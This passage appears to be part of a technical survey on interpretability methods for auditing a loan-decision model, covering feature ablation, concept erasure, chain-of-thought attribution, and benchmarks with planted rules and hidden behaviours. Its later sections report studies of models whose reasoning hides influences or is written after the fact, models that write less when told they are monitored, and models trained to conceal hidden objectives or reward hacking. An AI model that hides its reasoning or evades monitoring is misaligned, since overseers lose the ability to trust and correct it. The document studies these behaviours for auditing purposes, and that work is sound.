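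A sparse autoencoder split the activations at this layer into 16,384 features. The researchers ranked the features once by how closely each feature's direction aligned with the probe's direction, and once by the average size of the gradient of the decision score with respect to the feature. The top 100 features in the two rankings had only 12 in common, compared with 0.6 expected by chance, and the overlap stayed between 11% and 14% for lists of 16 to 200 features.

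The researchers then removed groups of features and counted how often the answer flipped between "True" and "False". Removing 16 features that ranked highly on both lists flipped 13% of answers, and removing 54 flipped 27%. Removing equally large groups flipped about 6% if the features ranked highly only for the probe and 1% if they were random. Every output was still a valid "True" or "False". The probe's score showed the opposite pattern, moving by 24% when they removed probe-only features and by 5% when they removed shared ones.

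On statements that the researchers had not used to rank the features, the difference was smaller, with 12.2% of answers flipped for shared features and 8.5% for probe-only ones. Further comparisons, averaged over five samples, also make the paper's title look somewhat too strong:

| What the researchers removed | Answers flipped |
|---|---|
| The whole probe direction | 18.1% |
| 16 features chosen by alignment and activation | 17.6% |
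| 16 shared features | 12.1% |
| 16 features most aligned with the probe | 6.1% |
| 16 features with the largest gradients | 5.4% |
| 16 random features | 0.8% |

The probe had found a direction that affects the answer, but its weights alone did not pick out the important features, because a feature can align closely with the probe and still rarely be active. The gradient ranking alone did no better, so an analyst should not treat either ranking as a list of causes.

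Palit and colleagues also ran the reverse experiment, removing features linked only to the next word. That word changed in 92% to 100% of cases, while the probes' scores barely moved. Both studies used small or medium-sized models, and Tiwari and colleagues examined mainly one probe at one layer.

### Flipped answers and truthful answers

The model had been told to answer wrongly. In a test on 800 statements, removing the 16 shared features lowered its share of factually correct answers from 40% to 33%. One might expect the opposite, with the model becoming more honest once its use of truth was disrupted. Of the 90 answers that changed, 86 went from "True" to "False" and 4 went from "False" to "True".

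These features had been adding to the score for "True". Without them, the score fell, in some cases below zero, which changed the answer to "False" whether or not the statement was true. The drop in accuracy implies that about 74 of the 90 flips replaced a right answer with a wrong one. Of the 90, 86 were from "True" to "False" and 4 were the reverse. That ratio exaggerates the imbalance, because the model had answered "True" to 710 of the statements, but "True" answers were still more likely to flip (12% against 4%).

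The features therefore influenced the verdict, but they did not switch the model between honesty and deception. A lender who erases a race direction and sees many denials become approvals could make the same mistake by calling the model fairer, because the edit might have raised every applicant's score. The lender needs to check whether the gap within counterfactual pairs has shrunk and whether the model still distinguishes good loans from bad ones.

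### When erasure changes nothing

Suppose the analyst erases the racial makeup of the district at layer 16 and the gap between the two versions of the Carter file stays at 1.1. This supports only the conclusion that the gap did not depend on what the analyst erased at this layer and token position. The model may still use racial makeup in other ways.

An activation may hold the information in a form that no linear probe can read, such as whether two of its entries are equal. Activations with equal entries and activations with unequal entries can then have the same average, so LEACE would not change those entries.

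The information may also have affected the verdict by another route. Makelov and colleagues note that a model can represent the same feature in several places, or that backup components can take over. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT might use phrase boundaries in earlier layers. When they hid the word that BERT had to predict, erasing information about where phrases end lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%, while erasing random directions lowered it to 57.3%. The lack of an effect in the main experiment therefore did not fully hold in this version of the task.

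Features with opposite effects can also cancel each other out. Tiwari and colleagues flipped 31% of answers by removing 96 shared features, but only 10% by removing all 126, because the other 30 pushed the score in the opposite direction. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can also miss the relevant information. For a probe that detects cheating in code, the SAE's reconstruction preserved only 26% of the probe's signal, so removing SAE features barely changed the probe's original predictions.

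A subtler problem arises when race and creditworthiness are correlated. Suppose 25% of the files from majority-Black districts and 75% of the others show strong finances, and erasure leaves these average values along some direction:

| | Majority-Black districts | Other districts |
|---|---|---|
| Strong finances | 3 | 2 |
| Weak finances | 1 | 0 |

The overall average is 0.25 × 3 + 0.75 × 1 = 1.5 for majority-Black districts and 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 0 = 1.5 for the others. Erasure is complete by the test of equal averages, but the averages for the two groups of districts still differ by 1 among applicants with similar finances, which is the comparison that matters most in a discrimination case.

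In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) prove that linear erasure cannot avoid this conflict. The averages can be equal both within each row and overall only if strong and weak files have the same average, which would remove the linear signal about finances. In their experiments with medical images, LEACE left the presence of a chest tube detectable among patients with the same diagnosis. Their alternative erases the differences within each diagnosis, but the diagnosis itself still reveals something about the tube.

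An analyst who finds no effect should therefore train new linear and nonlinear probes on the edited activations, at this layer and later ones, and test them among applicants with similar finances. The analyst should also check that the procedure can detect a real effect, for example by erasing the debt ratio and seeing whether *m* responds to it less. If the new probes can't recover the erased information, the debt test shows the expected drop, and the gap changes by no more than 0.05 across many pairs, the lender can say that the postcode effect in these files depends little, if at all, on the erased information.

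## Decisions reached after written reasoning

So far, the model has answered each loan file with a single word. Many current models first write hundreds or thousands of tokens of reasoning, called a chain of thought. The network runs once for each token, and each run takes the file and all the tokens written so far as input. A verdict after 600 tokens of reasoning therefore depends on 600 earlier runs. Tracing the last run shows only how the file and the finished reasoning produced "Deny".

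Models usually pick each token at random, weighted by its probability, so the same file can lead to different reasoning and different verdicts. In 100 runs, the model might approve Carter's loan 40 times. This approval rate is more useful than the decision score *m* of a single run, because *m* will be strongly negative whenever the reasoning ends with the conclusion that the lender should refuse.

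Gradients also cannot pass through sampling. A backward pass from *m* scores every word of the file and the reasoning, but it treats the reasoning as fixed, because choosing a token is a discrete step with no derivative. The scores therefore leave out any effect a different postcode would have had by changing what the model wrote. Activation patching leaves out the same effect if the analyst keeps the text fixed. If the model instead writes new text after the patch, the analyst has to compare averages over many runs.

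### Swapping the reasoning

The reasoning is a mediator between the file and the verdict. An analyst can replace it without access to the network's activations, by supplying substitute reasoning and letting the model continue from it. The formulas for an attention head's effects also apply, with the reasoning in place of the head and the approval rate, averaged over many samples of the reasoning, in place of *m*.

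For the Carter file and its copy with postcode 4290, the approval rates might be:

| | Reasoning written for 4170 | Reasoning written for 4290 |
|---|---|---|
| File with 4170 | 40% | 64% |
| File with 4290 | 45% | 70% |

Changing the postcode and letting the model reason again raises the approval rate by 30 percentage points (the total effect). Replacing only the reasoning raises it by 24 points (the indirect effect), and changing only the file raises it by 5 (the direct effect). Most of the postcode's influence therefore passes through the written words. The direct effect includes everything else, including information the model carries in its activations at the reasoning tokens, because those activations depend on the file as well as the words.

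The 24 points may overstate how much the reasoning itself matters. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) reports that small Qwen models, when given a completed chain of reasoning, tend to read off the answer stated in it instead of retracing the steps. If the swapped text ends with "I would approve this loan", the model may copy that verdict. The analyst should therefore cut each text off before the first sentence that gives a verdict. The analyst should also check for texts that name the postcode, since they will contradict the other file.

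A large indirect effect also doesn't show that the stated reasons are true. For postcode 4170, the model might write that a debt ratio of 41% is too high, and for 4290 that 41% is manageable. The postcode would affect the decision through the text, even though the text doesn't mention it.

### Resampling one sentence at a time

In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) measure how much individual sentences in the reasoning matter, which swapping the whole text does not show. They stop the reasoning just before a sentence, let the model continue from there 100 times, and compare the final answers with those from 100 continuations that keep the sentence. From the first set, they count only the runs in which the model's new sentence differs in meaning from the original, because a paraphrase reveals little about whether the sentence mattered.

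Their measure of importance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which expresses how far apart two probability distributions are. Suppose the model approves 30% of the time after writing "This district has a poor record" and 60% of the time when it writes something different at that point. The importance of the sentence is

0.6 × ln(0.6/0.3) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.7) ≈ 0.19

This number is never negative, so an auditor should also report the two approval rates, which show that the sentence counted against the applicant.

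Bogdan and colleagues applied the method to a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model, DeepSeek R1-Distill Qwen-14B. They chose ten difficult maths problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and analysed one correct and one incorrect solution for each. Sentences that set out a plan or expressed doubt, such as those that reconsidered an earlier step, influenced the answer more than sentences that recalled facts or did calculations.

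An older method that needs less computation gave a different result. It interrupts the model after each sentence, prompts it for an immediate answer, and measures how much the answers change from one sentence to the next. By this measure, calculations mattered most. But a calculation may be the inevitable result of a plan the model made earlier, in which case its effect should be attributed to the plan.

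One problem asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first reasoned that five digits of four bits each make 20, overlooking that the first digit begins with a zero in binary. In its thirteenth sentence, it decided to convert the number to decimal, which eventually led to the correct answer, 19. Resampling showed a sharp rise in accuracy at that sentence. Making the model answer immediately after the sentence did not reveal this rise, because the model had not yet done the conversion. In a loan file, a sentence such as "Let me consider the location first" could similarly matter more than the arithmetic that follows.

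The researchers checked their resampling results by blocking all attention to one sentence and measuring how much the model's predictions for later sentences changed. The two methods agreed in direction for 19 of the 20 solutions, with an average correlation of 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. The researchers consider this substantial, given the noise and that blocking measures direct effects while resampling measures total effects. The correlation is too weak for an auditor to treat the two methods as interchangeable.

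Like other removal tests, resampling can miss redundant reasons, such as a point the model would have made two sentences later anyway. It also takes a lot of compute. The solutions averaged 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens, so generating 100 continuations from every sentence takes about 14,400 runs and 30 million tokens per solution. A loan verdict with 20 sentences of reasoning needs 2,000 much shorter runs.

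The finding about plans may not carry over to loans. *Flying Pigs, FaR and Beyond* (2025) applied the same kind of analysis to logic problems whose premises contradict the facts. The most influential sentences on these problems recalled facts or dealt with uncertainty. Sentences that planned or calculated became the most influential only when the prompt made the model first acknowledge that the premises were counterfactual.

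### Tracing the verdict through the text to the file

Resampling identifies important sentences in the reasoning, but an applicant wants to know which facts in the file mattered. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) connects those facts to the reasoning with a method called CAGE. The nodes in its graphs are pieces of text, not learned features as in circuit-tracer's attribution graphs. CAGE can use any input attribution method to score how much the prompt and all earlier sentences influenced each sentence the model wrote. It sets negative scores to zero and scales the rest so that the influences on each sentence add up to 1.

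Suppose the reasoning consists of one sentence, "The property may be hard to resell", which owes 0.9 of its influence to the postcode and 0.1 to the debt ratio. The verdict owes 0.6 to that sentence, 0.1 directly to the postcode and 0.3 directly to the debt ratio. CAGE adds up the routes:

postcode = 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.64

debt ratio = 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.36

Counting only the direct influences would have rated the debt ratio three times as influential as the postcode. For longer texts, CAGE puts all the direct influences in a matrix *A* and calculates *A*(*I* − *A*)⁻¹, where *I* is the identity matrix. This equals *A* + *A*² + *A*³ and so on, with each term covering routes one step longer than the last.

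Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE with five attribution methods on Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. In one test, they added irrelevant sentences to maths problems and measured coverage, the proportion of relevant sentences whose attribution was within 50% of an equal share. In a problem with four relevant sentences, for example, a relevant sentence counts if it gets between 12.5% and 37.5% of the attribution. CAGE had better coverage than direct influences alone in 17 of 20 comparisons, by 40% on average. For Qwen 3 4B, coverage rose from 0.19 to 0.44 when the underlying method removed one sentence at a time, but only from 0.38 to 0.41 with Integrated Gradients.

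This test assumes that the model relied about equally on every sentence it needed, which nobody checked. The deletion tests, which removed prompt sentences in order of their scores, are better evidence of faithfulness. In the main results, CAGE did better than direct influences in all 80 comparisons on three datasets, with average gains of 11% on two datasets and 16% on the maths problems.

Setting negative scores to zero is a serious limitation for decisions about people. Carter's income may have made "Deny" less likely and nearly changed the verdict, but CAGE would still give it a score of zero. Walker and Ewetz argue that negative values make the totals unstable as they pass through the graph, and report that keeping them made the results substantially worse. They present the graph as a simplified model of influence, not a description of the network's computation. An auditor can use the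 graph to choose which fields to change, then have the model reason again from the start about the altered file.

### Whether the stated reasons are the causes

Researchers have doubted written reasoning for some time. Bogdan and colleagues cite *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael and colleagues, 2023) and *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) as reasons not to assume that a model's text matches its internal reasoning.

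A common way to test this is to add a hint to a question, such as an expert's supposed opinion, and check whether the reasoning acknowledges the hint when it influences the answer. *Lie to Me* (2026) did this with reasoning models whose weights are public. The rates of acknowledgement for four types of hint were:

| Type of hint | Acknowledged |
|---|---|
| Consistency | 35.5% |
| Sycophancy | 53.9% |
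| Grader | 77.7% |
| Unethical | 79.4% |

Consistency and sycophancy hints apply social pressure through earlier answers or expert opinion, while the other two types involve breaking rules. The study had predicted that grader hints would be among the least acknowledged because models would find them harder to detect. It also found that rates differed by as much as 50 percentage points between models, so a rate measured on one model is a poor guide to the rate for another. A loan officer's note that "this one looks like a refusal" resembles the social hints, so its influence could plausibly be missing from the model's reasoning.

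These rates measure whether the text mentions one known influence. A model could mention a hint and still give a misleading account of everything else. Reasoning can also be faithful without naming the hint, as Zaman and Srivastava show in work cited by *Lie to Me*. Models also omit influences when there are no artificial hints. Arcuschin and colleagues found such omissions in loan decisions, and hiring models have given reasons that hid a bias.

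For the Carter file, an auditor can calculate the minimum number of denials that were caused by the postcode but whose written reasoning omits it. The model denies the loan in 60 of 100 runs with postcode 4170 and in 30 of 100 with 4290, so the postcode accounts for at least 30 denials. If the reasoning mentions the postcode or the district in only 10 of the 60 denials, it omits the postcode in at least 20 of the denials the postcode caused. The auditor cannot tell which denials these are, because some of the 60 would have happened anyway.

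### Predicting the verdict before the reasoning

A model's written reasons might not match the causes of its answer because it had settled on the answer before writing them. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) tested this with difference-of-means probes on the residual stream. The probes could predict the model's final answer from activations from before the reasoning. Steering along the probe's direction changed the model's answer, so the information had a causal effect as well as being decodable.

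When steering led to a wrong answer, the reasoning sometimes changed to fit it. Some texts supported the answer with false premises, others had true premises from which it did not follow, and many had both false premises and faulty inferences. This shows that a model can write a justification for an answer its reasoning did not produce, although steering may lead to worse reasoning than an ordinary early inclination toward an answer.

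A probe that predicts the verdict before the written reasoning begins gives only limited evidence that the model has already settled on it. The activation before the first word of reasoning is identical in every run on the same file, so the probe makes the same prediction every time. If the model approves Carter's loan in 40% of runs, no probe at that point can be right in more than 60% of them. Across many files, a probe can also succeed by detecting high debt, which usually leads to denial. The analyst should therefore compare the probe's accuracy with that of a simple prediction from income and debt alone.

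A model's stated reasons can be true even if it reached its verdict before writing them. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* concludes that its probes probably detect concepts that are sufficient to determine the answer, rather than a separate feature for the answer itself. In the loan model, such a concept might be heavy debt. If the model leans towards denial because of the debt and then writes that the debt is too high, its explanation is accurate.

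On some tasks, the answer clearly depends on the written steps. *The Last Word Often Wins* gave 200 school maths problems to two Qwen models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, and stopped them after each reasoning step to ask for the answer. The answer was rarely available at the start and emerged gradually. So the models needed the steps to reach a conclusion, although they had copied one when given a finished text. A loan verdict may be different, because a model can answer "Approve" or "Deny" immediately, whereas a small model can rarely do several steps of arithmetic without writing them out.

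### Hard problems without visible reasoning

More capable models depend less on written reasoning. In December 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, based on its tests of models before release. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), reports that GPT-6 Astra, without writing down any working, solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. For the earlier models AISI tested, the limit was about 6 minutes. Both times estimate how difficult the problems were, not how long the models took.

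OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links this ability to some changes in architecture and to how well the base model, the model before further training, predicts text. OpenAI expects reasoning to become harder to monitor as models improve, though it calls its measures imperfect. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), the technical report behind the AISI post, that some of the properties that make models possible to oversee are weakening faster than AISI had anticipated.

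If a model can do 40 minutes' worth of competition maths without writing anything, it can probably weigh the six fields of a loan file the same way. A written paragraph about debt ratios is then no evidence that the model needed the paragraph to decide. But a model that can decide without written reasoning may still rely on that reasoning when it does write it out. Only an intervention, such as swapping in different reasoning, can show whether a particular model does so on a particular task.

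Models are also getting better at controlling what their written reasoning contains. When AISI told models to leave specified content out of their reasoning, recent models did so better than earlier ones, according to 凤凰网. They still had difficulty keeping this up over tens of thousands of words, but the reasoning for a loan decision is far shorter. Because the models were explicitly instructed, the test does not show how often they omit things in ordinary use. 凤凰网 also reports that OpenAI found agents write noticeably less reasoning when told that they are being monitored. An auditor should therefore collect reasoning with the same prompt used for real applicants, with no mention of an audit.

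A lender can check how much its model depends on written reasoning by asking for verdicts on the same counterfactual pairs with and without it. If the postcode gap is 30 points either way, the model doesn't need written reasoning to produce the gap, and probing and patching the model as it gives its immediate answer is a sensible way to look for the cause. If the gap appears only with reasoning, the analyst should resample the reasoning sentences to find where it arises.

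## How the methods do when the right answer is known

Nobody knows the true reason for the Carter denial, so nobody can check an explanation against it. So that they can check their methods, researchers also test them on networks where they know the answer. Some use networks with random weights, which have learned nothing and so contain no mechanism to find. Others train a model to follow a rule they chose and see whether a method can find it.

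### Networks with nothing to find

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. In a standard analysis, areas of the fish's brain seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures. The analysis tested many points without correcting for the number of tests. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, a thousand tests will produce about 50.

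*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that input attribution, probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. In the paper's simplest example, a BERT model with random weights processed 300 sentences from film reviews. Some directions in its activations correlated with whether the review was positive, and a probe predicted this better than chance.

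Correcting for the number of tests removes the weak correlations, as it did for the salmon. Probe results are harder to correct, because layers with random weights scramble their input without erasing it. The words "wonderful" and "dreadful" start as different vectors and usually stay different, so a probe can learn which activations go with good reviews. A random network would also produce different activations for postcodes 4170 and 4290.

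The same concern arose earlier with image classifiers. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues randomised the weights of trained networks and found that the resulting saliency maps could still look plausible. A map that outlines a bird looks like a good explanation of the answer "bird", even if randomising the weights has erased what the network learned about birds.

Causal methods can also give false explanations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites research by Sutter and colleagues in which causal abstraction produced explanations of random networks. If the search is flexible enough, a method such as distributed alignment search can match a network to an algorithm it does not implement.

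### Random copies as a control

The obvious remedy is to run the same method on copies of the model with random weights and compare the results:

*p* = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well) / (1 + number of random copies)

If a probe for racial makeup is 90% accurate on the loan model, and probes on 3 of 100 random copies do at least as well, *p* is 4/101, or about 0.04. With 20 copies, the smallest possible *p* is 1/21, or about 0.048, so 20 copies are just enough for a test at the 5% level.

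This control greatly changed the results of three probing experiments in the same paper. Probes for the sentiment of film reviews beat guessing at every layer of BERT, but they weren't significantly better at any layer than probes on 100 random copies of the model. Probes for parts of speech beat the random copies only in the middle layers. The third experiment used probes on a small Pythia model to predict the location of places from their names. The word embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in location, and adding random layers reduced this to about 38%. The trained model's final layers did significantly better than the random ones, so training did contribute to the result.

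Comparing the probe's results on the trained model and on random copies shows whether training added to what any network would pass on from its input. Even if a probe for racial makeup does no better on the loan model than on random copies, the model may still use information that was already in the input.

### Sparse autoencoders under the same test

Researchers often judge a sparse autoencoder by how well its features can be described in words. A language model writes a description of a feature from examples, and is then scored on how well it can use the description to identify which tokens activate the feature in other texts. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) compared these scores for trained Pythia models and random copies. In the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, the scores for the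 trained and random versions overlapped. Scores were much closer to chance when every occurrence of a word got a new random embedding.

In random networks, most features responded to one token or a handful, while features in later layers of the trained models responded to a wider range of tokens. The scores did not capture this difference. For a feature in a random network, a description such as "activates on the word *mortgage*" is accurate and easy to test, but it describes the input rather than anything the network learned.

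Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, with about 20 active at a time. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real models, four types of SAE each reproduced about 71% of the variation in the activations. But three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions, and the fourth recovered 43%. The SAEs found mostly the common directions. A feature for a single postcode would be rare, so an SAE could easily miss it while still reproducing most of the variation.

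They also trained SAEs on real activations with some parts fixed at random values or held close to them. These scored about as well as ordinary SAEs on how well their features could be described (0.87 against 0.90) and on targeted edits to the model's knowledge (0.73 against 0.72). However, one of the restricted versions could still learn a good deal, because its directions only had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting values, which allows a learned part 0.6 times as long as the whole vector. The results are therefore stronger evidence against the usual scores than against SAEs.

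### Several explanations of one behaviour

A trained network contains a mechanism, but the evidence may fit several incompatible accounts of it. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if enough data would single out one value. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested whether explanations of neural networks are identifiable in this sense.

Researchers trained a tiny network, with two hidden layers of three neurons, to compute "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. A network could do this in more than one way. It could check that at least one input is true and that they are not both true, or it could check for "first but not second" and "second but not first" and accept either.

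The network was small enough for the researchers to examine every possible circuit. They found 85 that gave the right answer for every input, and each had on average about 536 consistent interpretations of its neurons as logic gates. They also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for neurons that could represent the intermediate steps. They found 159 matches that passed every swap test, including some for each algorithm.

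The problem was worse in larger networks. Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, up to about four tasks. Language models are far larger than these networks but also perform far more tasks, so we cannot infer from these experiments how many explanations a language model's loan decision has.

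*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes two peer-reviewed papers that gave contradictory explanations of the same mechanism. A third paper found that both were partly correct, but that their results could not be compared because their methods differed.

The two attention heads that each detect proof of income show how such conflicts arise. Either head is enough for approval, so a circuit with just one of them, whichever it is, reproduces the decision on every file. The two single-head circuits are the same size, so choosing the smallest does not help. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* analyses a case like this and shows that further interventions can settle it. If the analyst switches on the first head for a file with no proof of income, the full model's score rises. A circuit with only the second head predicts no change, so it is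 wrong. Only the circuit with both heads predicts the results of all such tests correctly.

In that example, the analyst knows which heads to switch on. In a large network, finding the interventions that distinguish between the explanations is an unsolved problem. Replacing one head on one pair of files still has a definite, measurable effect, but that effect isn't enough to establish that this head is *the* place where the model handles proof of income.

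Either one-head circuit is enough to predict the model's decisions correctly. But if a lender wanted to stop the model from using this information and disabled only the head in its circuit, the decisions would not change.

### How much circuits vary

Circuits also depend on the sample of inputs and the settings that researchers use to find them. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) measured the exact effect of each connection in GPT-2 on many inputs. The standard deviation of a connection's effect was often about half its average. When they approximated the effects with attribution patching, the standard deviation often exceeded the average. Some of this variation is real, since a connection can matter more for one applicant than another, but the approximation evidently adds noise.

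They then drew 100 random samples from the same data, found a circuit for each, and compared the circuits by their overlap:

overlap = connections in both circuits / connections in either circuit

Across three models and three simple language tasks, the average overlap was 0.56. It was about 0.8 with newly generated data of the same kind or paraphrased prompts instead. The circuits were less stable in the two Llama models, with about a billion parameters, than in the smallest GPT-2.

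The settings could matter even more. On a task where a Llama model has to name a later year than the one in the prompt, one group of settings gave a circuit with 28 connections and another gave a circuit with 10. The two circuits shared only three of their 35 distinct connections, an overlap of 0.09. They still disagreed with the full model about equally often, on 19% and 20% of inputs. An auditor who saw only one of them would have no reason to suspect that the other existed.

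Many of the circuits in the study were poor, which may explain part of the instability. The circuits from the resampled data disagreed with the full model on 44% of inputs on average. The researchers also note that instability does not prove that several explanations are equally good, because more data or better estimates might reduce the instability. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if the average overlap is above 0.8 over at least 100 resamples.

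### Explanations as statistical estimates

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes treating an explanation as an estimate, like a figure from a survey. Researchers would state in advance which questions the explanation should answer and what form it may take. They would then report its error and uncertainty, compare it with random networks or other controls, and list any rival explanations that fit equally well.

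These requirements are sensible, and most need little computation. Comparing a model with random copies, for example, doesn't require training a new language model. But the paper calls that comparison a low bar. A circuit can do far better than anything in a random network and still be one of thousands that fit. Other controls are narrower. Randomising a single block tests whether that block's training mattered, and a partly trained copy shows whether a property appeared early or late. Reporting uncertainty also cannot correct a badly chosen question. An analyst who considers only circuits for the debt ratio will get an explanation in terms of the debt ratio, however carefully they measure its error.

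### Decision rules planted in 720 models

Random networks can reveal false discoveries, but they cannot show whether a method finds a mechanism that exists. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) tested this by fine-tuning 720 copies of a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model to make yes-or-no decisions by known rules. Each rule was a decision tree that used one to four of the input's ten named fields. The decisions were whether to buy a car, whether to choose a film, and whether to violate a safety policy under different levels of oversight.

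They also controlled what the models said about their decisions. A third of the models learned to give their true reasons, a third learned to give no reasons, and the rest learned to cite a false rule based on entirely different fields. For example, a model in the last group might decide by the oversight level, logging and estimated risk, but cite the user's authorisation and the complexity of the request. This design lets them measure the value of internal access separately from the value of asking the model.

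The researchers show mathematically why that separation matters. The most that a tool's output can add to the accuracy of an ideal predictor is

gain ≤ √(½ × *I*)

Here *I* is the information the output adds about the model's next decision, beyond what the examples, the stated reasons and the new input provide. If *I* is 0.005 nats, the gain is at most 5 percentage points. If the stated reasons already contain the model's whole rule, *I* is zero, so even a perfect tool adds nothing.

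In the experiment, GPT-5.1 received ten random inputs with the model's decisions, usually with the output of one tool for those inputs. It proposed a rule, and GPT-4.1 applied the rule to 90 new inputs. The table gives the percentage of the model's decisions that the rule predicted correctly. The last column gives the F1 score for how well the rule identified the right fields in models that gave no reasons. This score is 100 if the rule includes all the right fields and no others.

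| Information besides the ten examples | No reasons | True reasons | False reasons | Fields (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 | 61.6 |
| The model's stated reasons | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 | 65.7 |
| Gradient | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 | 73.6 |
| RelP | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 | 78.4 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 | 62.1 |
| SAE features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 | 63.2 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 | 60.2 |

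Asking the model was the best method when it told the truth and the worst when it lied. Of the methods that use the model's internals, RelP, which Zhong and colleagues used here to score the input fields, helped most, adding about 4 to 6 percentage points. The plain gradient added about 3. SAE features, circuit tracing and the logit lens, which converts activations from earlier layers into token scores, gave little or no help.

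The gradient methods were better at finding the right fields than at predicting decisions, because knowing that a field matters is not enough to know the threshold. For rules with four fields, RelP raised the F1 score from 34 to 57 but accuracy only from 57% to 61%. It helped most when examples were scarce. With three examples instead of ten, it led by about 10 points in accuracy for models that gave no reasons or false ones.

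A program without access to the models' internals did about as well as the gradient by using the fact that the rule was a decision tree. It generated many trees that fitted the ten examples and took the majority answer. It was right 77.1% of the time for models that gave no reasons and 78.5% for models that gave false ones. An auditor of a real lending model would not know the form of the rule, but the result suggests that a good guess about it can help as much as a gradient.

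### Whether a field mattered or was merely there

Zhong and colleagues investigated why the other tools helped so little. For 80 of the car-buying models, they turned each tool's output into one importance score per field. They then measured how much of the variation in these scores depended on which field it was, and how much more they could explain by knowing whether the rule used that field:

| Method | Which field it was | Whether the rule used it |
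|---|---|---|
| RelP | 3.4% | 55.5% |
| Gradient | 5.3% | 19.0% |
| Logit lens | 46.8% | 2.3% |
| SAE activations | 10.2% | 2.1% |
| SAE features ranked by gradient | 0.5% | 0.1% |

The logit lens gave some fields, perhaps including colour, high scores in every model, whether or not the model's rule used them. These scores reflected what the input was about. A gradient is traced backwards from the decision, so a field that doesn't affect the decision should get a low score.

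The comparison somewhat disadvantages the tools that did badly. Their scores depended on the field's name appearing among the predicted tokens or in the written descriptions of SAE features, but a model can use a field without producing its name. The SAEs also came from a public collection trained on ordinary Gemma models, so they may have had no feature for a rule the model learned later.

The main comparison did not include probes or exact activation patching, and the investigator could not choose its inputs. A lender, however, could change each of the ten fields in turn and see which changes reversed a decision. *Pando* therefore provides good evidence that gradients give more information about a decision than several more elaborate tools, but not that they are better than well-chosen counterfactual pairs.

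### Hidden behaviours and an investigating agent

Auditors often have to find out what is wrong with a model without knowing what kind of problem to look for. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) studies this harder task using 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, secretly favouring Russia's interests, or criticising proposals to regulate AI. Half learned the behaviour from example conversations and half from invented documents that described it. The researchers then trained every model not to admit to its behaviour, half with a milder method and half with a stronger one.

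The investigator was another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model it was investigating, and in most conditions it had one other tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any was right.

With chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The three best tools needed no access to the internals of the model under investigation. In each, a helper model wrote many varied prompts, and the tool returned the responses. The investigator succeeded in 58.0% of runs when the prompts made the model under investigation continue plain text, 53.2% when they made it write the user's next message, and 51.6% when they made it complete an answer the tool had begun. Without a helper to write the prompts, these techniques were no better than chat.

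SAEs and the logit lens added little overall. Steering the model towards honesty reduced the success rate to 22.3%, partly because the steered models reported faults they did not have. But internal tools helped in some cases. For one model that opposed AI regulation, the investigator succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with chat and 8 of 16 with SAEs, whose features related to regulation and criticism of government. Having the model complete prepared answers succeeded in 15 of 16 runs.

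The text-based tools' advantage came mostly from models trained on documents. Having these models continue plain text succeeded in more than 80% of runs, probably because they reproduced the kind of document they had learned the behaviour from. On models that had learned from conversations and had the stronger training against confessing, no tool beat chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. A lending model was probably never trained on descriptions of its own biases, so the 58% success rate is likely too optimistic for an audit of such a model.

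An earlier test used human investigators. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in how its training rewarded it, and to conceal that objective. Sheshadri and colleagues report that three of four teams discovered the objective. This shows that people can succeed at such a task, but a test with only four teams and one model provides little evidence about which tools are best. The teams also could not repeat the test once they knew the answer. *AuditBench* used an AI investigator so that each test could be repeated many times.

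### Information the investigator fails to use

A tool with a low success rate may still provide useful information. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the investigator often ignored a tool, followed misleading results, or failed to draw the right conclusion from good evidence. In one case, the model's hidden fault was cheating on programming tests. SAE features pointed to the formatting of programming problems, but the investigator asked general questions about coding and missed the fault.

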